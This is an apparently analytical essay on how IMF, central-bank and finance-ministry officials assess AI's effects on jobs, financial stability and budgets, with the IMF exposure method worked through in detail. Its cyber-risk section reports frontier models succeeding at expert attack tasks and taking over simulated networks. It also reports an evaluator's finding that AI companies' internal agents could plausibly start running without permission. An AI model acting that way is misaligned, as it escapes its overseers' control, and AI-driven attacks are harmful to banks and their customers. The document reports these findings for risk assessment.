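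In February she described a very significant impact on jobs, and in October no apparent one. These statements are compatible if she meant the mix of jobs in February and the total number in October, and in both months she did talk about demand moving between kinds of work. Few people who saw only the headlines would have made that distinction.

IMF researchers estimated in January 2024 that about 40 percent of jobs worldwide, and 60 percent in advanced economies, were exposed to AI. Georgieva was still citing both figures in October 2026. AI had improved a great deal by then, but the figures stayed the same because of how the researchers had calculated them.

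### How the IMF arrived at 40 and 60 percent

The figures come from *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), an IMF staff discussion note. It carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not the IMF's, but the figures became the IMF's best-known statement about AI.

The first step was to score how exposed each occupation is. For this they used an index that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The index starts from ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension. Crowd workers rated how closely each ability relates to each use. Oral comprehension, for example, scored 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition. The sum of an ability's ten ratings is its exposure, and an occupation's exposure is a weighted average:

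exposure of occupation = sum of (exposure of each ability × its weight) ÷ sum of weights

The weight is how common the ability is in that job multiplied by how important it is. Here is the calculation for an office clerk, with three abilities instead of 52 and invented numbers.

| Ability | Exposure of the ability | Weight in a clerk's job | Exposure × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | 6 | 16 | 96 |
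| Oral comprehension | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Hand steadiness | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | | 32 | 164 |

The clerk's score is 164 ÷ 32, or about 5.1. A dishwasher relies mostly on hand steadiness, so the weights might be 1, 4 and 16, which gives a score of about 2.8. Cazzaniga and colleagues called an occupation highly exposed if its score was above the median for all occupations.

The second step was to separate the jobs that AI would probably help from the jobs it would probably replace. IMF economists scored each occupation on how likely society is to keep a person in charge. They rated six aspects of the work from 0 to 100: face-to-face contact, responsibility for others, difficult physical conditions, serious consequences of error, lack of structure and length of training. The average, divided by 100, measures "complementarity", which ranges from 0.31 for people who cut and trim materials by hand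 to 0.78 for oral surgeons, with a median of 0.58.

If the clerk scores 55, 40, 35, 50, 45 and 40, the average is about 0.44. That is below the median, so the method puts the clerk in the group that AI is more likely to replace. Judges are also highly exposed to AI because they spend their days reading and reasoning about text, but their errors are grave and few societies would let software sentence people unsupervised. The method therefore puts them in the group that AI is more likely to help.

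Finally, the researchers counted the workers in each group, using employment data for 142 countries.

| Share of employment (%) | Exposed, AI more likely to help | Exposed, AI more likely to replace | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| Emerging market economies | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Low-income countries | 8 | 18 | 26 |

### Why exposure does not measure job losses

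Because the cut-off is the median, about half of all occupations count as highly exposed by definition. The ranking of occupations, and therefore the 60 percent figure, could have been the same if AI had been half or twice as capable in 2024. The figure mainly reflects that rich countries employ many people in offices and few on farms. Cazzaniga and colleagues warn that their scores show only whether one occupation is more exposed than another.

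Estimates of how many jobs are exposed to AI also depend heavily on how exposure is defined. In the calculation by Daron Acemoglu that produced the most pessimistic productivity estimate, jobs that AI could substantially affect account for 20 percent of American wages. By the IMF's method, almost 60 percent of American workers are in highly exposed occupations.

Neither the scores nor the shares include a date. Business Today reported that Georgieva said AI would affect 40 percent of jobs "in the next few years", but the researchers wrote that the pace of adoption is hard to foresee. They also left out what AI costs and how much time it saves.

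AI's effect on jobs also depends on demand for what firms sell. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates two effects that follow when a firm adopts AI. The firm becomes more productive, which can increase its need for all kinds of workers, and particular workers' tasks change, which can reduce the need for some of them. Suppose a firm with ten clerks uses AI to halve the clerical time that each order takes. The clerks are equally exposed to AI however many orders come in, but the firm needs six of them if lower prices bring in 20 percent more orders and all ten if orders double.

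The IMF's figures could also understate the danger. The complementarity scores depend on the economists' judgement of what societies will tolerate, and Cazzaniga and colleagues expect the protection they imply for some jobs to change as AI makes fewer mistakes. If that protection disappeared, the share of jobs in advanced economies that AI is more likely to replace would rise from 33 to 60 percent. The 2021 index covers software that finds patterns and makes predictions, but not systems that act on their own. An official who expects AI to do much more than that has good reason to be more alarmed than the IMF's figures alone would justify, but cannot cite them as proof.

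### What the IMF found in 2026

In January 2026 the IMF published better evidence than exposure scores. Jaumotte and colleagues searched millions of online job advertisements for skills that were rare or unknown in the early 2010s. About one in ten vacancies in advanced economies listed at least one such skill. More than half of these were in information technology, and a growing share involved AI, but the count also includes skills such as telecare and social media marketing.

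Georgieva (2026) reported this accurately on 14 January in *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work*. At Davos nine days later, she changed it to "One in 10 jobs is already enhanced", which Bove (2026), in *AI productivity gains are making the rich richer*, took to mean enhanced by AI. Georgieva added that people in these jobs earn more and spend more in restaurants and shops, so total employment seems to rise slightly. In February she told an Indian interviewer that one in ten American jobs required "AI-enhanced skills", and that the total effect on employment was, surprisingly, positive.

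The results from Georgieva's staff do not support that. In American local labour markets, employment is 1.3 percent higher when the share of vacancies asking for any new skill rises by one percentage point. In Germany there is no significant effect on employment. When her staff looked at new AI skills alone, they found no gain in overall employment in the United States. The most encouraging part of Georgieva's message was therefore based on results for skills that mostly had nothing to do with AI.

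The note's most worrying result concerns highly exposed occupations with little protection. Five years after AI skills appeared, employment in these occupations was 3.6 percent lower in regions where employers wanted more of those skills than in other regions. This gap between regions does not show how many jobs the whole country lost. Because the note came out in January 2026, a five-year effect must come largely from AI skills that employers were already asking for by about 2020. The result is therefore evidence about an earlier kind of AI, and today's systems could have larger effects.

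The economists expected the losses to fall on mid-paid office workers, young workers and some IT specialists. Georgieva added in her blog post that, according to early evidence from the United States, generative AI reduces entry-level hiring, especially for tasks that software can automate. In October she cited IMF research on Asia and the Pacific, where employers' demand for workers had fallen by about 10 percent in occupations highly exposed to AI, while demand for people who can use AI was growing.

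### What central banks see in the labour market

Central bankers describe a weak job market in which AI's effect is hard to find. Karin Kimbrough, an economist who works with LinkedIn data, told the New York Fed's panel that AI had created some jobs and had not significantly added to job destruction. Hiring had slowed more in industries exposed to AI than elsewhere, but the gap had begun before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and had recently narrowed. She thought a late stage of the business cycle explained the pattern better than AI did.

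Federal Reserve Board staff economists reached a similar judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper based mostly on analysis from June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) called the effects on the labour market "small and somewhat mixed". In May, Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed said she did not see mass unemployment or displacement from AI (investingLive, 2026). In November she told an audience at Stanford that she looks for AI's effects in growth, productivity, inflation and the labour market. *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum* (Daly, 2026) describes a technology-driven boom in growth, but she said nobody knows exactly when the expected disruption will come.

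The Bank of Canada also has to separate the business cycle from lasting change. In May its external deputy governor, Nicolas Vincent (2026), discussed the causes of recent shifts in Canadian employment in *Canada's labour market*, subtitled "between cycles and structural change". The distinction matters for interest rates because lower rates can bring back jobs lost in a slowdown but do much less for an occupation that employers no longer need.

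American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026 and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, HRD America reported in December. The government's first estimate of unemployment for May 2024, when Georgieva spoke in Zurich, was also 4.0 percent. A consulting firm cited by Fortune counted nearly 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 that employers blamed on AI, a tiny share of the roughly 20 million layoffs and dismissals in an ordinary year.

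Low unemployment is weaker evidence against Georgieva's view than it seems. Barr noted in a February speech that job creation had been close to zero over the previous year and that the labour force had hardly grown either. When employment and the labour force are both flat, the unemployment rate stays the same, however hard it is to find a first job. The rate also leaves out anyone who is not looking for work, such as a graduate who gives up and goes back to university. In the same speech, Barr considered a "jobless boom", in which output grows quickly but employment does not.

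### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence for Georgieva's view comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, published in August 2025 and revised a year later. They used records from ADP, America's largest payroll company. In the first version, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work since late 2022, after controlling for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

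Atkinson and Yamco (2026), economists at the Dallas Fed, found a similar pattern. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, they report that employment fell in more exposed occupations only among younger workers, mainly because fewer people moved into these jobs from outside the workforce. Layoffs mattered less. This is what one would expect if employers were reducing staff by not hiring. Atkinson and Yamco think AI has raised the national unemployment rate only slightly.

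Other research points the other way. Erika McEntarfer, who until recently ran the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, told a conference in March that unemployment in the most exposed occupations was rising "much more slowly than it is rising for everyone else", according to Stanford (2026). The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that adopting AI had essentially no effect on either, according to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*.

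These findings may be more compatible than they seem. The Danish study follows people who already have jobs, so it misses graduates whom nobody hired. McEntarfer's comparison has a related gap, because official statistics usually sort unemployed people by their last occupation, which leaves out anyone who has never had a job. AI could therefore be making first jobs harder to get without much effect on people already in work.

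That is not yet proven. Firms usually cut hiring before they lay anyone off, so an ordinary slowdown also hurts the young most. Kimbrough's point about timing also suggests that part of the decline in exposed industries has other causes. In Singapore, 74.4 percent of university graduates found full-time work in 2025, down from 79.4 percent in 2024. The country's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, a former finance minister, cited weaker demand for first jobs when he appeared with Georgieva in Bangkok. The one-year fall is large, but one country's figures aren't enough to tell how much of it was due to AI.

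### Whether the warnings outran the evidence

Georgieva's claim in February 2026 that the impact was already very significant went beyond the evidence. Her staff had just found a moderate effect in one group of occupations and none on total employment. Her October message, that there was no visible effect on total employment and that young people were at risk, matches the research much better. The Zurich warning is harder to judge because she did not say what would happen or when. She was wrong if "very little time" meant a year or two, because unemployment was at the same level two and a half years later.

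Her defenders can reply that a warning about jobs is useful only before the damage shows. A student who chooses a course in 2026 will look for work around 2030, and a government that waits for youth unemployment to rise before changing what universities teach will help nobody until years later. Official statistics also show structural changes late, as John Williams of the New York Fed pointed out about productivity. Jaumotte and colleagues note that people often recognized the damage from industrial robots and computers only afterwards. Shanmugaratnam made the same argument in Bangkok, urging governments to treat the problem as long-term and not wait for a crisis.

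This is a good argument for acting early, particularly because most of what Georgieva recommends would still be useful if the warning proved wrong. She wants more training, unemployment insurance and something like Denmark's "flexicurity", which lets firms hire and fire easily and supports workers between jobs. These would help workers who lose their jobs for any reason.

But the argument justifies warning of a risk, not describing the damage as already present. Exaggeration can also do harm. If AI turns out to help most people in exposed occupations, students who avoided those careers will have chosen badly, and officials who warned too early will find it harder to get attention when the evidence is stronger. The 60 percent figure is particularly unhelpful to students because it groups clerks with judges. The split between 27 and 33 percent, which Georgieva mentions less often, would be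 more useful to them.

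## The view that AI is a danger to the financial system

Financial supervisors talk about AI more concretely than other economic officials do. They can order a bank to hold more capital or repair its computer systems, whereas Kristalina Georgieva can warn governments that AI will eliminate jobs but cannot make them prepare.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) monitors Britain's financial system for systemic risks, meaning dangers that could spread from one firm to the rest, and publishes a report on them twice a year. The Fed, the IMF and the BIS publish similar assessments. Officials at these institutions worry about a crash in AI shares and in the debt that pays for data centres. They also worry about financial firms acting alike because they rely on the same few AI models, and about AI that can break into the software of banks and payment systems.

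### Share prices and data centre debt

In October 2025 the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, traded at 28 times its companies' expected yearly profits, compared with a ten-year average of 23, according to Insurance Journal (2025). If the ratio returned to 23, prices would fall by 18 percent with profit forecasts unchanged, or by 34 percent if investors also cut those forecasts by a fifth.

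At its meeting on 2 October, the FPC warned that "material bottlenecks to AI progress", for example in power or data, could harm valuations. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025), released on 14 October, estimated that risky assets were priced well above their fundamental value. The Irish Times reported in *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025) that AI-related companies had produced about 80 percent of that year's gains in US shares, and that the market depended more heavily on a few companies than it had in the dot-com boom.

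Five weeks later, Jefferson (2025) found the dot-com comparison less worrying in *AI, the Economy, and Financial Stability*. Shares in dot-com companies more than tripled between 1996 and 1999, slightly faster than AI shares had risen since 2022. But the leading AI companies had large and growing profits, while many dot-com companies had little or none. Investors were also paying much less for each dollar of those profits than they had at the dot-com peak. More than 1,000 dot-com companies had listed their shares by then, and adding "dot-com" to a company's name was enough to raise its share price. Jefferson counted only about 50 listed companies that focus on AI, though he conceded that enthusiasm for private AI companies is harder to see.

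His last comparison has held up least well. He said AI companies had borrowed little, so a change in sentiment about AI might do less damage through credit markets. But he added that they were starting to borrow more and that he would watch the trend closely. By then, 30 percent of the market contacts the Fed surveyed named a turn in sentiment about AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 9 percent in the spring.

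The borrowing grew quickly. At the end of 2025 the five hyperscalers accounted for 3 percent of outstanding US investment-grade debt, meaning bonds from companies with strong credit ratings. By early May 2026 they had sold more than 15 percent of that year's new bonds, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July. AI companies also issued 41 percent of new high-yield bonds, which weaker borrowers sell, not counting bonds that only replaced old ones. In November the Bank expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 figure, and put their debts and other commitments at over $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that the $4 trillion includes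 leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit, so most companies would owe their full share only if many of these commitments came due.

Losses on AI investments can spread beyond shareholders when the investments are funded by debt. A company does not have to pay back its shareholders, but if it cannot repay its lenders, they lose money and may lend less to other businesses. The FPC pointed out that most AI debt so far runs for more than ten years, although a data centre can become outdated much sooner if it cannot house the latest chips. A company could still be repaying the loan on a data centre that no longer earns enough to cover it.

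The FPC also worries about circular financing. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion, although no outside customer has spent anything. If the laboratory then fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

Investors who buy shares with borrowed money can make a fall in prices steeper. Some exchange-traded funds promise twice the daily return of the shares they hold. Such a fund might use $100 of its investors' money to hold $200 of shares. If the shares fall by 10 percent, it holds $180 of shares but has only $80 of its investors' money left, so it has to sell $20 of shares to restore the two-to-one ratio, which pushes prices down further. These funds are small, with about $200 billion of assets in the United States, but hedge funds' borrowing to buy shares rose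 by around 40 percent in the year to mid-2026.

AI companies now make up about half the value of the S&P 500, which accounts for about half the value of the world's shares. A crash would therefore affect pension funds and savers around the world. Bank of England staff estimated in July that a 45 percent fall in US share prices, together with a jump in companies' borrowing costs, would reduce British GDP by 2.2 percentage points. British banks had already withstood harsher conditions in stress tests.

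A smaller fall took place in November, when companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of value in a single week. Some hedge funds made it worse by selling shares to reduce their borrowing. Prices then partly recovered, and other markets barely reacted. The FPC was only partly reassured, because in a larger crash the same funds might also have to sell government bonds. Investors also expect AI-driven growth to make public debts easier to repay. If they stopped expecting it, heavily indebted governments could face higher borrowing costs.

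The warnings about share prices have so far been early or wrong. An index of chipmakers' shares rose by 97 percent in the first half of 2026, so an investor who sold in response to the October 2025 warnings would have missed a large gain. The warnings of a bubble are hard to disprove because officials gave no date.

The view that AI endangers the financial system does not imply doubt about the technology. In *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*, published in September 2026, Hernández de Cos (2026), the general manager of the BIS, compared AI with the canals of the 1830s, the British railways of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom. These were all real breakthroughs that attracted more money than they could repay. He thought a correction could be worse this time because households hold more of their wealth in shares. In October Andrew Bailey,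 the governor of the Bank of England, made the same point more briefly in the remark that Dina (2026) uses as a headline, *‘Not everybody always wins’*.

Officials disagree about the urgency. In April 2026 the IMF listed AI investment among growing vulnerabilities that "may be less urgent". In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee called US technology valuations "particularly stretched". Yet in November it planned to lower the minimum capital that banks must hold, while keeping a 13 percent benchmark for major banks, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). The timing suggests that the committee does not expect an AI crash to bring down British banks, and that it expects investors and borrowers to suffer most of the damage.

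### Many firms relying on a few models

Banks and investment funds use AI to decide whom to lend to and what to buy and sell. If many of them use the same model, or models trained on similar data, they may all decide to sell at the same time.

Suppose ten funds hold the same bond, and each fund that sells lowers the bond's price by 1 percent. Bad news lowers the price by 5 percent. If the funds use different models, one might sell after a fall of 5 percent, another after 7 percent and the rest after larger falls. The first fund's sale brings the total fall to 6 percent, and the selling stops. If all ten use the same model and sell after a fall of 5 percent, the price ends up 15 percent lower, three times the initial fall, even though each fund's decision was sensible on its own.

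Investors who follow similar strategies can deepen a market fall even without AI. In October 1987 many American investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fell, and their selling contributed to a drop of more than a fifth in share prices in one day. AI could make such episodes faster and more common. Tao Zhang, the BIS's chief representative for Asia and the Pacific, warned a conference in Mumbai in October 2025 that similar models could respond to stress in the same way and trigger large sales of assets (Zhang 2025, *Artificial intelligence and central banks*). He added that pricing software trained on similar data might raise prices in step, as a cartel would, without any agreement.

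The FPC had set out its own framework six months earlier in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), which covered AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions, AI in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers and external cyberattacks. A year before Zhang's speech, the IMF had put AI in the title of its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024* (2024) and advised authorities to prepare for "potentially transformative changes". According to the Spanish think tank Funcas (2026), the Financial Stability Board published a report in 2024 on how AI could spread trouble through the financial system and what supervisors should monitor. In 2026 the board proposed twelve principles for how financial firms should govern AI and manage its risks.

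This danger has the least evidence of the three. Officials have explained how AI models could cause a market fall by acting alike, but have not pointed to a case where this happened. Hedge funds amplified the November sell-off by reducing their borrowing, which they would also have done without AI. Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. Breeden (2026) rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

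Better AI would not necessarily reduce the risk. If one company's model forecasts markets much more accurately than other models, more funds will want to use it. Similarly, the FPC noted in July that banks may come to depend on a handful of AI companies to find and repair flaws in their software. If one of those companies had an outage, many banks could lose part of their protection at the same time.

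### AI that finds flaws in banks' software

Officials reacted much faster to AI that can attack computer systems. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Nagel warned about, on 7 April 2026 and released it only to selected partners. Eight days later, Reuters reported that the ECB planned to question banks about the risks. In May, Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos AI model triggers global cyber risk review* reported that Anthropic would brief global regulators. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) names the Financial Stability Board as the audience.

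The Bank of England, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier models the same month. On 19 May, six weeks after the announcement, the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors promised to share more information and to map the cyber risks of AI models. By comparison, the BIS published its chapter on AI and the economy 19 months after ChatGPT's release. PYMNTS's *ECB Governor Sounds Warnings on AI and Stablecoins* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, wrote in May that AI was "significantly transforming the cyberthreat landscape", and that José Luis Escrivá, governor of the Bank of Spain, gave a warning two days later.

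In the BIS staff paper *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) explain why AI is so good at cyberattacks. A cyberattack has a fixed sequence of steps, and at each one the computer under attack returns an error message, a log or a password. The model can tell at once whether a step has worked and try something else if it hasn't. On expert-level tasks from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Mythos succeeded 68.6 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, succeeded 71.4 percent of the time. Both took complete control of a simulated company network in some attempts.

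A full attack would cost about $5,000 to $10,000 in computing with Mythos and about a fifth as much with GPT-5.5. The cheapest models cost $50 to $100 per attack, although they are presumably less likely to succeed.

Defenders can use the same models, but they have a harder task. Suppose a bank has 1,000 computer systems, each with a 0.1 percent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The chance that at least one system has such a flaw is 63 percent, and halving the risk on every system lowers it to 39 percent. Hernández de Cos said in Mumbai that AI may therefore tilt the balance in favour of attackers.

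Finding software flaws can cause problems because someone has to fix them all. Security databases recorded about ten critical flaws a day from 2022 to 2025 and almost twenty a day after 1 April 2026, though Aldasoro and colleagues caution that the count also reflects a growing software industry. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual rate. Browsers update automatically, but banks have to test each fix with the old systems that handle people's money. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, including some at banks, with no attacker involved.

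The FPC considered three possible outcomes in July. In the best, banks and their suppliers repair flaws faster than attackers can use them, but this takes constant work and causes occasional outages. In the middle one, large banks cope, but an attack on a smaller supplier that many of them share disrupts them all at once. In the worst, AI improves quickly, attackers get access to it, and the backlog of flaws grows so large that a single attack could halt payments or trading across the system.

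The evidence for the worst outcome is still incomplete. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks had no defenders, and the FPC noted that success there does not prove that AI can reliably break into a well-defended bank. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in May that AI companies' internal agents could plausibly start running without permission but could not robustly sustain it. Even so, the FPC told firms not to assume that these limits would last.

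Keeping the best models private delays wider access to their capabilities, but perhaps not for long. The FPC cited evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag the best closed ones by four to eight months. On that estimate, models about as capable as Mythos would have become freely available between August and December 2026. The FPC warned about open-weight models again in November.

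### Weaknesses in encryption

Banks use encryption to keep messages secret and to check that payment orders come from the customer. In its November report, the FPC warned that future quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do some calculations much faster, could break today's encryption. It urged a faster but orderly move to methods that such computers could not break, according to 中财网's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026).

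On 5 December, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reported that unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies withheld the details and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The FPC had attributed this danger to quantum computers, but the AI models found the weaknesses without one. According to the companies, the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected, so the FPC's remedy still holds.

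Security agencies, not central banks or finance ministries, gave the first official assessments. The US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks on 2 December to "immediately accelerate" the change of encryption. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the finding was new and valid but saw no immediate threat. To change its encryption, a bank has to replace it in cash machines, payment cards, mobile apps and links to other banks while keeping them all working.

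### The same officials on interest rates

The officials who describe these dangers in detail are much vaguer about growth, inflation and interest rates. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026), Bailey spoke about both the dangers and the economy in Zurich on 9 November, and said that AI investment was helping British economic activity but did not estimate how much.

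| Speech | On growth and monetary policy | On financial stability |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson, November 2025 | "Likely still too soon to tell" what AI means for monetary policy | Compares profits, share prices, number of companies and debt with the dot-com period |
| Hernández de Cos, September 2026 | The neutral rate could end up higher or lower, depending on the scenario | Explains why attackers have an advantage and how circular financing hides risk |
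| Bailey, November 2026 | AI investment supports activity, with no estimate | Frontier AI has increased the risk of cyberattacks |

The difference between rate-setters and supervisors comes mostly from their mandates. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year of an attack that stops payments for a week. A rate-setter can leave it out of a baseline forecast because it probably will not happen in any given year, but a supervisor has to prepare for it because it will probably happen at least once in twenty years.

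Mistakes also have different consequences. If the FPC exaggerates the cyber risk, banks spend too much on security, whereas a rate-setter who exaggerates AI's effect on productivity raises inflation for everyone. Supervisors also have better evidence than rate-setters, because they can count software flaws within days and do not face the recognition problem that Williams described.

The Bank of England is a good test of this explanation. Bailey and three of his deputy governors, Sarah Breeden, Clare Lombardelli and Dave Ramsden, sit on both the FPC and the committee that sets British interest rates. Their view of how fast AI will progress cannot change between committees, so the contrast in what they say in the two roles must come largely from the questions they have to answer.

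The FPC also uses much more recent evidence about what AI can do than the 2023 experiments behind many productivity estimates. In July 2026 it cited METR's finding that the length of software task an AI system can complete was doubling about every four months, compared with an earlier estimate of seven. The latest models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 hours. Over two years, task length would grow 64-fold at the faster rate and 11-fold at the slower one.

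Not every official responsible for financial stability was as up to date. Zhang said in October 2025 that AI models struggled with logical reasoning and lacked true understanding. Three months earlier, an AI system had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Mythos followed six months after his speech.

The FPC's warnings also cover opposite outcomes for AI. AI shares would fall if progress disappointed investors, while the worst cyber outcome requires progress to continue quickly. A supervisor has to prepare for both. Rapid progress could also lower share prices. The FPC noted that software companies' shares had fallen early in 2026 when new AI models made investors doubt their businesses. In July it did not consider what would happen to borrowers if AI took over much of people's paid work, and left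 the labour market to later work by the Bank. Its warnings therefore cover loans to companies that build AI in far more detail than mortgages to people whom AI might replace.

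## What finance ministries say about AI, growth and tax revenue

Finance ministries have mostly talked about the prospect that AI will speed up growth and raise tax revenue. They have talked less about job losses, which would reduce income tax revenue and could also lead to the missed mortgage payments that worry bank supervisors. Budgets provide a check on the ministries' optimism because they need a growth forecast, and in several countries someone other than the minister chooses it.

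### The United States

In February 2026, Trump administration officials were projecting growth of 3 to 4 percent for the year, citing investment in factories and AI data centres (Lawder and Cowan, Reuters). The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO), whose forecasts Congress relies on, projected in January that growth would average 1.8 percent in 2027 and 2028 (CBO, 2026). It named the adoption of generative AI as one of several forces supporting growth, while slower growth of the labour force, caused by lower immigration, holds it down. American Action Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters* notes that CBO was more pessimistic than both the Fed and the White House budget office.

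CBO projects that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. That would make output 1 percent higher by 2036, Fortune (2026) reported. The same projections show 2.4 million fewer working-age Americans in 2035 than CBO expected a year earlier, a reduction of about 1 percent. On CBO's figures, then, AI does little more than offset the loss of workers from lower birth rates and the immigration crackdown.

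Philip Luck, an economist at the think tank CSIS, thinks even this is premature, according to a July 2026 summary of his argument by the Chinese business news site Huxiu. American labour productivity grew by 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022. Luck compared industries and found that the number of surplus staff firms had kept during the pandemic explained the acceleration, while none of six measures of AI use did. He estimates that each change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth changes federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years, and that the government would have to borrow up to $2.2 trillion more if the whole acceleration faded.

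The larger figure has little to do with AI. By Luck's rule, CBO's AI assumption is worth about $300 billion, compared with projected deficits of $24.4 trillion over the period. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* describes four unfavourable economic scenarios that each add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits, so a mistake about AI would be about the size of an ordinary forecasting error.

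Even a much bigger AI effect on growth would leave the United States with a debt problem. CBO expects federal debt to rise from 100 percent of GDP to 120 percent by 2036, when it will reach $56 trillion, according to *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) from CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower deficits. If AI added 0.8 points a year to growth, the top of the IMF's range, instead of 0.1, GDP in 2036 would be about 7 percent higher than CBO projects and debt about $2 trillion lower. Debt would then be roughly 108 percent of GDP, well below 120 percent but still higher than today.

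The calculation also assumes that interest rates stay constant, although in the textbook model faster growth raises them. If the savings from an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth rise steadily and total $300 billion over ten years, they reach about $55 billion in the tenth year. An extra 0.1 percentage points of interest on $56 trillion of debt costs $56 billion a year once the Treasury has refinanced all of it. Over a long enough period, higher rates could offset most of the savings from growth.

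Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, reports economists' warnings that other factors, including longer lives, a shrinking labour force and an AI arms race, could offset AI's benefits to the budget. If AI improves medicine, for example, the government will pay pensions for longer. Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-sparked economic miracle will not save the federal budget*, argues that AI is unlikely to produce the trillions of dollars in yearly savings that would spare Congress hard decisions.

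### Britain

When the British government launched its AI action plan in January 2025, it cited an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if the country fully embraced it, which would be worth an average of £47 billion a year over a decade.

Yet the Treasury declines to say how much of this it believes. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked the chancellor, Britain's finance minister, to have faster productivity growth from AI modelled by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that makes the forecasts behind the budget. The written answer, HM Treasury's *Economic Situation* (2025), left all estimates of AI's impact to the OBR. In September the chancellor was asked whether she assumed productivity gains from AI in her own modelling. In HM Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister who replied,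 Emma Reynolds, described plans to expand publicly funded computing for research twentyfold and to build "AI Growth Zones", then again referred to the OBR.

In its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the budget on 28 October, the OBR expects AI to add 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth by the medium term. That is nearly a fifth of the 1.1 percent growth it expects in 2031. In November 2025 it had estimated that AI could add as much as 0.8 points within ten years, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025), but most of this would come in the second half of those ten years, after the period the budget covers.

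The OBR has become cautious because of its own forecasting record. According to its *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity*, it cut its assumption for medium-term productivity growth from about 2.2 percent to 1¼ percent over ten years. New data suggest that some of this pessimism was excessive. In September 2026 British statisticians changed how they estimate hours worked, which raised their estimate of average annual growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4 to 1.0 percent. This 0.6-point revision is three times the effect that the OBR expects from AI. Output per worker barely changed, so tax revenue should not change much either, but the revision shows how hard it would be to find AI's contribution in these statistics.

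The OBR looked for AI's effect on productivity by industry. In information and communication, output per worker grew 7.6 percent annually between late 2024 and mid-2026, up from 1.3 percent in the previous two and a half years. But it had grown 5.6 percent annually before the pandemic. Productivity growth also picked up in hotels and restaurants, where few people would attribute it to AI.

### What a tenth of a point is worth

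The OBR publishes sensitivities, which show how much the government's finances change when one assumption changes and everything else stays the same. If GDP in cash terms grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly from 2027-28, the current budget, which excludes investment spending, is £5 billion worse in 2029-30 and £9 billion worse in 2031-32.

A simple formula comes close to these figures:

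lost revenue ≈ shortfall in yearly growth × number of years × GDP × share of GDP that the government collects.

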